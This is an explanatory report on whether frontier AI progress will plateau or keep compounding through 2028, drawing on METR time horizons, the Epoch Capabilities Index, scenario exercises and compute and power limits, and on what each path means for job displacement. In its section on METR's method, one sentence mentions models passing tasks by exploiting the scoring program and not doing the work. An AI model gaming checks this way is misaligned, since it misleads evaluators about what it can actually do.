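# Will AI capability gains plateau or keep compounding through 2028, and what would a plateau change for jobs?

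## What a plateau would mean and why jobs depend on it

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. The first ones to reach a wide public were chatbots, which answered one message at a time. Developers now also run frontier models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little or no human help, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Agents can therefore take over some of the work that firms used to pay people to do. Frontier models have improved quickly for several years. Researchers disagree about whether they will keep improving at that pace through 2028, and forecasts of how many workers AI will put out of a job depend largely on the answer.

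Developers use computing power, or "compute", for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. During pretraining, a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. During reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, which makes it more likely to use the successful methods again. During inference, the model answers questions or carries out tasks, and more compute lets it reason at greater length, check a result and try again.

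In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the progress in generative AI from 2012 to 2023 to larger models, more data and more training compute. Compute for training frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. In 2024 and 2025, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also drove progress. Disappointing returns from one of these sources therefore need not cause a plateau. Hobbs and colleagues see some signs that size alone was already bringing smaller gains than developers had expected, while models overall were still improving fast.

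### Three things people call a plateau

A plateau is a lasting fall in the rate of capability gains, so one weak release or a quiet half-year does not count. The term covers both a complete stop in frontier capability gains and a slowdown.

A full stop would need a strong cause, or several at once. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that current training methods could reach a hard limit with nothing new to replace them, that developers could run out of compute or data, or that investment could collapse. They draw a parallel with passenger aircraft, whose speed rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots because drag climbs steeply near the sound barrier. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, name tighter credit, public backlash and regulation among the conditions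 for a new AI "winter", a dormant period in research. The main argument against a full stop is that even disappointing methods tend to yield some progress. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months, and that improvement would have to stop entirely too.

A slowdown requires much less to go wrong. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has used about a hundred times the compute of the one before, so another step of the same size costs far more than the last. Investors who see shrinking returns may decline to pay for it. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for policymakers by the UK Government Office for Science, includes two slowdown scenarios. In one, progress slows after 2028 because of compute constraints, the limits of current model designs and a shortage of good data on specialized work. In the other, conflict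 between states disrupts the supply of chips. Capability still rises in both, and even the lowest capability score in the exercise describes systems substantially better than those of 2026.

The third case is a plateau in usefulness, where test scores keep rising but the value of AI at work does not. The capability that tests measure is still improving in this case, but an employer might not notice the difference. One possible cause is reinforcement learning, a training method that works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Gains there may not carry over to work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, even though the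 models' coding ability was still improving. This was one demanding task in a specialist field, so it shows that the gap exists but not how wide it is elsewhere. Employers can also cause a plateau in usefulness by giving agents too little access to company systems or too little freedom to act.

### Four paths to 2030

The OECD paper offers a set of paths for AI progress, described partly in time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with a stated success rate. For example, a model with a 50 percent time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert four hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

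| OECD path | Assumption about the time horizon | 50 percent horizon for software tasks, mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at twice its 2025 value | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days | Moore's law for computer chips |
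| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10 percent faster than the last | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

The days in the table appear to be 24-hour days. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of GPT-5, a 2025 model, at about two hours and 17 minutes. Eight doublings at seven months each, the long-run pace in the OECD paper, would raise that to about 585 hours. This is 24 full days, or more than three months of work for a person working 40 hours a week. On the "slows" path, where each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the last, the models of 2030 would handle tasks of two days, or 48 hours, which is a little over one 40-hour week.

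Hobbs and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the paths. The experts they consulted mostly expected something between "slows" and "continues", with low confidence, and some thought a halt was plausible.

Their evidence stops in October 2025, and the best model has already passed their lowest path. By February 2026, when the paper came out, METR's estimate of the best model's horizon had reached 12 hours, as GO-Science notes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate is rough, but even the bottom of the interval is above the four hours that the "stalls" path allows for 2030. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March she already thought that forecast was much too conservative.

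The four paths are still useful for describing how AI progress could unfold, but their capability levels are out of date, at least for software. Hobbs and colleagues allow for mixtures of the paths, such as rapid progress through 2027 followed by a plateau. AI would then level off at a far higher capability than the "stalls" path describes, and firms could keep finding uses for existing systems. For workers, how capable AI is when progress stops may matter as much as the fact that it stops.

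### From computing power to lost income

AI development can lead to lost income through a series of steps, and growth can stall at any of them. Compute and training methods produce capability. A capable model can do usable work if it is reliable enough and has the information it needs. Firms then adopt it. Adoption may lead to displacement, meaning that people lose jobs or paid tasks because AI does the work. Displacement may then lead to lost income that governments have to replace.

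More capable AI may not lead to job losses, and a common reason is reliability. *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (Tawil 2026), points out that a person may still have to check all the work of a model that is right 99 percent of the time, because nobody knows in advance where the errors are. Another reason is adoption, since a firm has to redesign its routines around the new system and decide who is responsible for mistakes. A firm that adopts AI successfully may also use it to produce more with the same staff. Workers who do lose their jobs may find others, though perhaps at lower pay.

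So far the early links have moved much faster than the late ones. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a US Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that investment in data centers has climbed sharply and that adoption is growing rapidly, yet most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Effects on the labor market so far look small and mixed. The aggregate figures could mean that the later links are only delayed or that some of them are blocked.

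AI researchers also expect a long lag. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but labor to be fully automated only by 2116. These forecasts are old, and the wording of such questions can shift answers by 10 to 15 years, but that shift is too small to explain the 69-year gap.

GO-Science built the same separation into its scenarios by scoring capability, adoption and displacement independently, each from 1 to 5:

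| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Of the two middle rows, Open Frontier has the weaker AI but the greater job displacement. Cheap models that anyone can download spread through technology, finance and professional services, and firms there lay off junior staff and some middle managers. In Augmented Growth the models are far better, but law, custom and scarce compute keep people involved in most tasks, and new jobs appear. These scores record the judgment of officials and experts about which futures are internally consistent, so they aren't evidence of how likely each one is. They do show that a careful forecaster can expect both a plateau and considerable job losses.

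Tawil reduces the wider debate to two disputes: how fast AI will improve and spread, and whether it will create enough new work to replace the work it takes over. A plateau would most directly affect the first. It would also have some effect on the second, because new jobs are less likely to make up for lost ones if AI quickly learns to do the new ones too.

### Averages and tails

Most forecasts of job losses give a central figure, but governments also need to know the displacement tail risk, which is the probability that displacement is too large and fast for ordinary job-finding and existing benefits to absorb. This risk can be serious even when the central figure is low. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 90 percent chance of displacing 1 percent of workers over a few years and a 10 percent chance of displacing 20 percent. The average is 2.9 percent, which matches neither outcome.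 If signs of a plateau then halved the chance of the bad case, the average would drop to 1.95 percent, but there would still be a one-in-twenty chance that AI displaces 20 percent of workers.

The distinction matters most for the transfer system, meaning any standing arrangement that gives people income other than wages. Examples are unemployment insurance, a basic income paid regularly to everyone, and a public fund that pays dividends. Unemployment insurance suits people who will soon find other work. In GO-Science's Transformation Economy, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and revenue from taxes on wages falls just as welfare spending rises. An arrangement that copes well with the average case could fail there because there would be too little money and too few vacancies.

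Sarma and colleagues draw a parallel with defense planning. Military planners prepare for contingencies that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle, without waiting for agreement on the probability of a war. But preparation costs money and a government cannot prepare fully for everything, so even a rough estimate of how much a plateau would reduce the chance of extreme outcomes is useful.

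### Why 2026 to 2028

Money is one of two things that make these years important. Hobbs and colleagues cite a projection that the five US companies with the highest capital spending would spend $736 billion in 2025 and 2026 together, and spending on that scale continues only if investors expect a return. Some observers doubt that they will get one. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a long-running Stanford study of AI as finding that scaling is hitting limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way". *The AI boom hits its ‘final stages’ as Anthropic goes public* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the forecasting firm Capital Economics believes the boom in AI shares is in its final stages. Both of GO-Science's slow scenarios include a market correction in 2028. In Slow Burn, the correction cuts business investment and bankrupts many start-ups, so some people could lose their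 jobs to the financial effects of a plateau even while it spared others from automation.

The other is research, where leading laboratories have set targets for automating the work of AI researchers. Success would strengthen research feedback, the loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. Recent measurements do not look like a plateau. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast gains in the abilities that matter for AI research, along with growing difficulty in measuring them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined one leading laboratory from the inside. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities have advanced since October 2025 at roughly twice their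 earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the change. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, progress would slow only if a shortage of compute or money outweighed AI's growing contribution to research.

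## How fast AI capability has been growing

Whether AI seems to be speeding up or leveling off depends on how researchers measure capability. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in pace, based on the company's own index of test scores, which has climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Public debate relies mainly on two other measures. METR's time horizon expresses capability in hours of human work. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score. Neither showed a plateau up to November 2026, but both have flaws that could hide the start of one.

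### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take from one minute to about 30 hours, such as fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) or writing a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes). The other seven are machine learning research problems that take about eight hours each. A program can score every task.

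To measure how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience and asked them to work as quickly as possible. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary mean does. It uses expert estimates where it has no reliable human times.

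METR then has each AI model attempt the same tasks, with six tries per task. The model is connected to a scaffold, a program that lets it use tools and run commands on a computer. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting the scoring program rather than doing the work.

Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve:

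P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β to the model's record of successes and failures. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and P is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50 percent horizons, which corresponds to a logistic curve with a slope (β) of about 0.86. On that curve, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours would succeed at 88 percent of one-hour tasks, 80 percent of two-hour tasks and 12 percent of 100-hour tasks. These rates are averages, and success varies a lot among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

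Finally, METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date. Steady doubling forms a straight line on this plot, and the line's slope gives the doubling time.

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes someone new to the work. When METR timed people on problems in its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An eight-hour task might therefore take someone who knows the code well perhaps as little as half an hour.

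### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. They noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, and later estimates suggest the same. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By early 2026, the usual estimate was about four months.

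Kinniment and colleagues used a new task suite for the November 2026 update. Newsroom America reports that it includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on tasks that called for judgment.

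| Period or date of estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Early 2026 | About 4 months | 8-fold |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The rows overlap, and the seven-month figure is a six-year average, so it partly hides the faster growth at the end of that period. A rough calculation still supports the newer figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of 50 minutes. Going from 50 minutes to a work week of about 40 hours by November 2026 is a 48-fold rise in 21 months, or one doubling every 3.8 months. At the seven-month pace, the horizon would be under seven hours by then.

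### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon comes mostly from software tasks, whereas the ECI draws on a broader range of tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built the statistical framework behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. It combines many benchmarks because each one covers only a short stretch of progress. Weak models all score zero on a hard test, even if some are better than others, and once models approach full marks, the test can no longer separate good ones from better ones.

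Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains the formula. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If the slope α is 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88 percent, and a model one unit below it scores 27 percent. Epoch works backward from the scores to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can still be placed on one scale if other models' scores link the benchmarks they were run on. The index covers about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, though most models have been run on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

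Epoch scaled its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The best score rose by at least 20 points in the 14 months before GPT-5 and by 16 more with GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Growth therefore did not stop in this period, but these scores do not show that it was still speeding up. A single score also hides differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with 170, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. The index also doesn't measure usefulness at work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that even the two models that now top the index fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

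### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests four measures for a change of pace: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

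A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a stiff one, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted results that were not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test.

On three of the measures, progress since 2023 had clearly sped up. Two straight lines fit the data best overall, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 was the exception, and a single straight line fit its results best. It allows models only five submissions and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. It also includes only about a year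 of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change in the rate of progress.

A pair of straight lines means that the pace rose once, around 2024, and then stayed at the new level. Several curves with ever-increasing growth fit the data nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine the rate. If the pace did rise only once, growth might slow again when the methods behind reasoning models have produced most of the gains they can. The three measures that accelerated also focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can easily check answers.

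The test was better suited to finding acceleration than a plateau, because only two of the eight curves, those that combine separate straight lines, could have bent downward. Epoch published it in April 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since.

### Weak points in the time horizon

METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which requires both tasks the model usually completes and many it usually fails. METR has had trouble making these harder tasks quickly enough. In January 2026, it enlarged its suite to 228 tasks (METR, 2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured how long people took on only five of the 31.

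Claude Opus 4.6 arrived within weeks. By Cotra's count, it solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four reliably. It failed so few of the long tasks that curves with very different time horizons fit its results about equally well, which is why the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's chart, the best-known one of AI progress, could not properly measure the best models for about half a year, until the November update.

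Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain too. METR's original calculation treats these times as exact and leaves out failed attempts, even though only 286 of the first 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because a task that many people fail probably takes longer than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent.

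The doubling time is more stable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the line up or down without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date of any milestone by a little over four months. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would be growing faster than METR's figures suggest.

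### No scale with equal units

Lewis makes a more basic objection, which better data would not remove. To say that progress is speeding up or slowing down, one needs a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements, just as each degree Celsius is the same change in temperature. AI has no such scale. Test scores can put models in order, but they can't show how far apart the models are. Someone who gets six answers right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but not 50 percent better.

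The distance between two models on the ECI depends partly on the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve, but more on which benchmarks are included. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 onward, and Lewis finds that they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older tests do. Reasoning models might therefore have pulled ahead on the index partly because test designers had begun to measure what those models do best.

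METR's first suites also combine two kinds of task. The single-step tasks make up roughly the easiest quarter, and the longer tasks seem to separate models more sharply. METR's trend steepens at about the point where models had mastered the short tasks and moved on to the long ones. If Lewis is right, the ECI and the time horizon don't independently confirm the 2024 acceleration, because the same kind of distortion affects both. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark that doesn't combine tasks in this way, shows no acceleration. Lewis acknowledges that this evidence is only suggestive, and Epoch's explanation fits the WeirdML result equally well. The November suite adds new, longer tasks to old ones, so the 3.6-month figure could also be distorted.

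Lewis also suggests that time horizons grow exponentially because the time people need for a task rises very steeply with its difficulty. A problem that takes a doctoral student an afternoon might take a child years of study. A steady gain in skill would then appear as repeated doubling when measured in hours. On METR's suite, each additional 6 percent of tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. Treating hours as a direct measure of capability leads to the strange conclusion that the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (a horizon of 293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) was larger than all the progress in AI before it.

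The objection affects the two kinds of plateau differently. Ranking models is enough to identify a full stop, because new models would no longer beat old ones on any test where higher scores were still possible. A slowdown is harder to define, because the same results can look like steady progress in ECI points and explosive growth in hours. Hours still have a practical meaning for employment, because a firm that could once give an agent five-hour tasks and can now give it 12-hour tasks can automate more work, whether or not the agent is twice as capable in some deeper sense.

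### The case that growth has already turned

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data support a coming plateau just as well as exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the 15 models METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises faster and faster until a turning point, then slows and flattens toward a ceiling. In the best fit, the turning point was June 6, 2025, so growth had already begun to slow. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve.

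That comparison is weaker than it looks. Ge and colleagues measured the errors on the same data they used to fit the sigmoid, and they caution that the two curves were fitted to minimize different quantities. They also measured error in the horizon itself, whereas METR works with its logarithm. Horizons in the data range from seconds to hours, so a small percentage error on the newest model counts for more than a complete miss on the oldest, and the curve that best fits the last few models scores best.

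Ge and colleagues also model the causes of this growth. They treat a model's horizon as the product of its base capability, which comes largely from pretraining, and a boost from reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. In their model, reasoning began to improve rapidly just as base capability leveled off, so the product kept rising as if it were a single exponential. They prove that a product of staggered sigmoids grows exponentially at first, slows as each component passes its turning point, and levels off after the last one. In their fit, base capability passed its turning point in November 2024, and reasoning would do so on June 6, 2026. Continued exponential growth would then depend on new breakthroughs, which they also consider plausible. They say they aim to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous one.

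### Why an S-curve looks exponential early on

The simplest sigmoid is the logistic curve. If K is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate, then the growth rate at any later moment is:

r × (1 − h/K)

The term in brackets is the share of the ceiling that remains. When the horizon is at a tenth of its ceiling, nine tenths remain, and growth is only 10 percent slower than at the start. The table shows how a doubling time that starts at 3.6 months would change.

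| Horizon as a share of its ceiling | Growth rate compared with the start | Doubling time at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 99 percent | 3.6 months |
| 10 percent | 90 percent | 4 months |
| 25 percent | 75 percent | 4.8 months |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 7.2 months |
| 90 percent | 10 percent | 36 months |

METR's data are too noisy to reliably show a change in doubling time from 3.6 to 4 months. The horizon would then take about 11 months to go from a tenth of its ceiling to half, and another 11 to reach nine tenths. Growth could therefore look exponential at the end of 2026 even if the horizon is close to its ceiling by the end of 2028.

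METR rejects the logistic curve because it has seen no sign of slowing and because small differences in early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That sensitivity also means the lack of slowing so far cannot show that there is no ceiling. Ge and colleagues accept that the data alone cannot rule out either view.

### What later models show

Later results rule out the turning point of June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling when it turns. GPT-5 came out two months after that date with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, so the ceiling could hardly be above four and a half hours. Opus 4.5 slightly exceeded that, and METR had published its result in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint by Ge and colleagues. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and the work-week horizon of November 2026 is nearly nine times the supposed ceiling.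 The comparison is rough because METR changed its task suite along the way, but its January re-estimates mostly stayed within the earlier margins of error, and corrections of that size would not close a ninefold gap.

The turning point of June 2026 is harder to test. The increase from 12 hours in February to 40 in November is 1.7 doublings in nine months, or one every 5.2 months, noticeably slower than the 3.6-month trend. This could just as easily be noise as an early sign of slowing. GPT-6 Astra came out before METR published its update, so the true interval is shorter than nine months. The two measurements also come from different suites, and the earlier one is very uncertain. If growth started to slow in June, most of the models behind the 3.6-month figure would have come out too early to show it. Results from the first half of 2027 will be a much better test.

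### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

Cotra's forecasts show how hard the horizon is to predict even a few months ahead. On January 14, 2026, Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. At the long-run pace of slightly less than two doublings a year, the horizon would reach somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised the central forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40.

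METR first published an estimate for Opus 4.6 on February 20, then corrected a calculation mistake on March 3, which put the estimate at about 12 hours. By March 5, seven weeks after making the forecast, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours. It relied less on the exact 12-hour figure than on the number of long tasks that Opus 4.6 had solved. Agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

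The November reading of about 40 hours is well above the January median, at the edge of the range Cotra then considered likely. It is also far below 100 hours, so the March guess will turn out too high unless the newest models have more than doubled the November figure. Cotra first gave too much weight to the long-run average and then, it seems, too much to one exceptional release. Anyone who announces a plateau after a weak release also risks giving too much weight to a single release.

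### Extending the trend to December 2028

If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. From February 2026 to December 2028 is 34 months. A doubling time of 3.6 months would allow 9.4 doublings in that period, multiplying the starting horizon of 12 hours by about 700. With a doubling time of seven months, there would be 4.9 doublings, and the horizon would grow by a factor of 29.

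The table also starts from METR's newest figure, with a work week counted as 40 hours and 25 months left to run.

| Path after the starting date | From 12 hours in February 2026 | From 40 hours in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 8,400 hours | 4,900 hours |
| Doubles every 7 months | 350 hours | 480 hours |
| Doubles every 3.6 months, then stops at the end of 2026 | 80 hours | 50 hours |

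Kwa and colleagues count 167 working hours in a month. The tasks in the top row would therefore take one person two and a half to just over four years. Those in the middle row would take two to three months, and those in the bottom row one to two weeks.

When the projection starts in February, the pace of growth affects the result more than the starting value does. The fast path leads to about 3,700 hours if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours and about 46,000 if it was 66 hours, a 12-fold difference. Switching from the fast path to the seven-month path lowers the result by a factor of 24, and if growth follows the fast path but stops at the end of 2026, the result is lower by a factor of about 100.

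The middle row already shows a plateau in the sense of a slowdown, because the doubling time has almost doubled. Even so, the horizon grows 12-fold in about two years. An S-curve could reach nearly the same horizon by the end of 2028. With a ceiling of 400 hours and an initial doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026 would grow to about 370 hours by December 2028. Growth would then be almost over, whereas it would continue on the seven-month path. Researchers could distinguish the two paths from measurements leading up to the end of 2028, but not from a single measurement at that point.

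The highest numbers are also the hardest to interpret. Cotra points out that a one-hour task, such as fixing a single bug, is nearly impossible to divide among several people, while a month-long project splits fairly naturally. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks and coordinate, they might keep making progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because somebody has to divide the project well and keep track of the whole. To the extent that it does work, the difference between 50 and 350 hours matters more than the difference between 350 and 8,400.

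Test horizons may also overstate what models can do at work. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizons projected from the ECI at 80 percent success are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its own research tasks.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected that, if their trend continued, AI's time horizon on METR's kind of task would pass one month of human work between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach one month in the summer of 2027 at the current pace, or in early 2028 at the old pace of doubling every seven months. It would stay below one month through 2028 only if the doubling time lengthened to about a year.

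## What could slow the inputs: compute, power, money and political limits

The doubling time would lengthen to a year only if something slowed progress considerably. Slower growth in compute could do so, and that growth has to slow at some point. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Most of that growth comes from higher spending, because the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year while the chip performance a dollar buys rises only about 1.5-fold. Each further fivefold increase takes more chips, electricity and capital than the last.

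The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Leading developers have expanded their compute faster than this by taking a larger share of the total. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples, a 20 percent share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. To keep quadrupling it, they would need worldwide investment in chips and data centers to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Four doublings would bring that investment to $16 trillion in 2031, or about 15 percent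 of current annual world output.

Compute would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute triples in one year, as it did in 2025, and spending then stays flat while chips keep improving at the current rate. If owners retire no chips, the stock still doubles the following year and grows 1.7-fold and 1.6-fold in the two years after that.

Developers have also increased training compute by training their models for longer, but that may soon stop. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and will reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs stop making economic sense. Training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. A comparison in *Slowdown After 2028* supports that figure. The raw speed of the largest training systems rose 3.55-fold a year between the chips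 that trained GPT-4 in 2022 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026.

### Data centers, power and chips

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the biggest sites under construction by the power their computing hardware could draw.

| Site | Power at completion | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 megawatts | 2028 |
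| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 megawatts | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 megawatts | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 megawatts | 2028 |
| SpaceX Colossus 2 | 1,531 megawatts | 2027 |

New Carlisle, the largest site in November 2026, could draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the average of about 800 that the city of San Diego uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of server power. At that rate, the Wisconsin site would cost about $100 billion.

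Colossus 2 is the data center with the most computing power, equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. Hyperion should then reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, 2.5 times the current record after 14 months. The record had been doubling every seven months, which would have quadrupled it over the same period. The wait for a larger site could slow the growth of the largest training runs in 2027. Developers can still add compute at other sites, though training one model across several sites is uncommon.

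So far, electricity seems to have influenced where companies build data centers more than whether they build them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that US developers favor states such as Texas, which have plenty of natural gas and fewer regulatory hurdles. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 projects above 100 megawatts announced since early 2021. The developers of the largest ones intend to generate their own power off the grid. However, some of the announced projects may never open.

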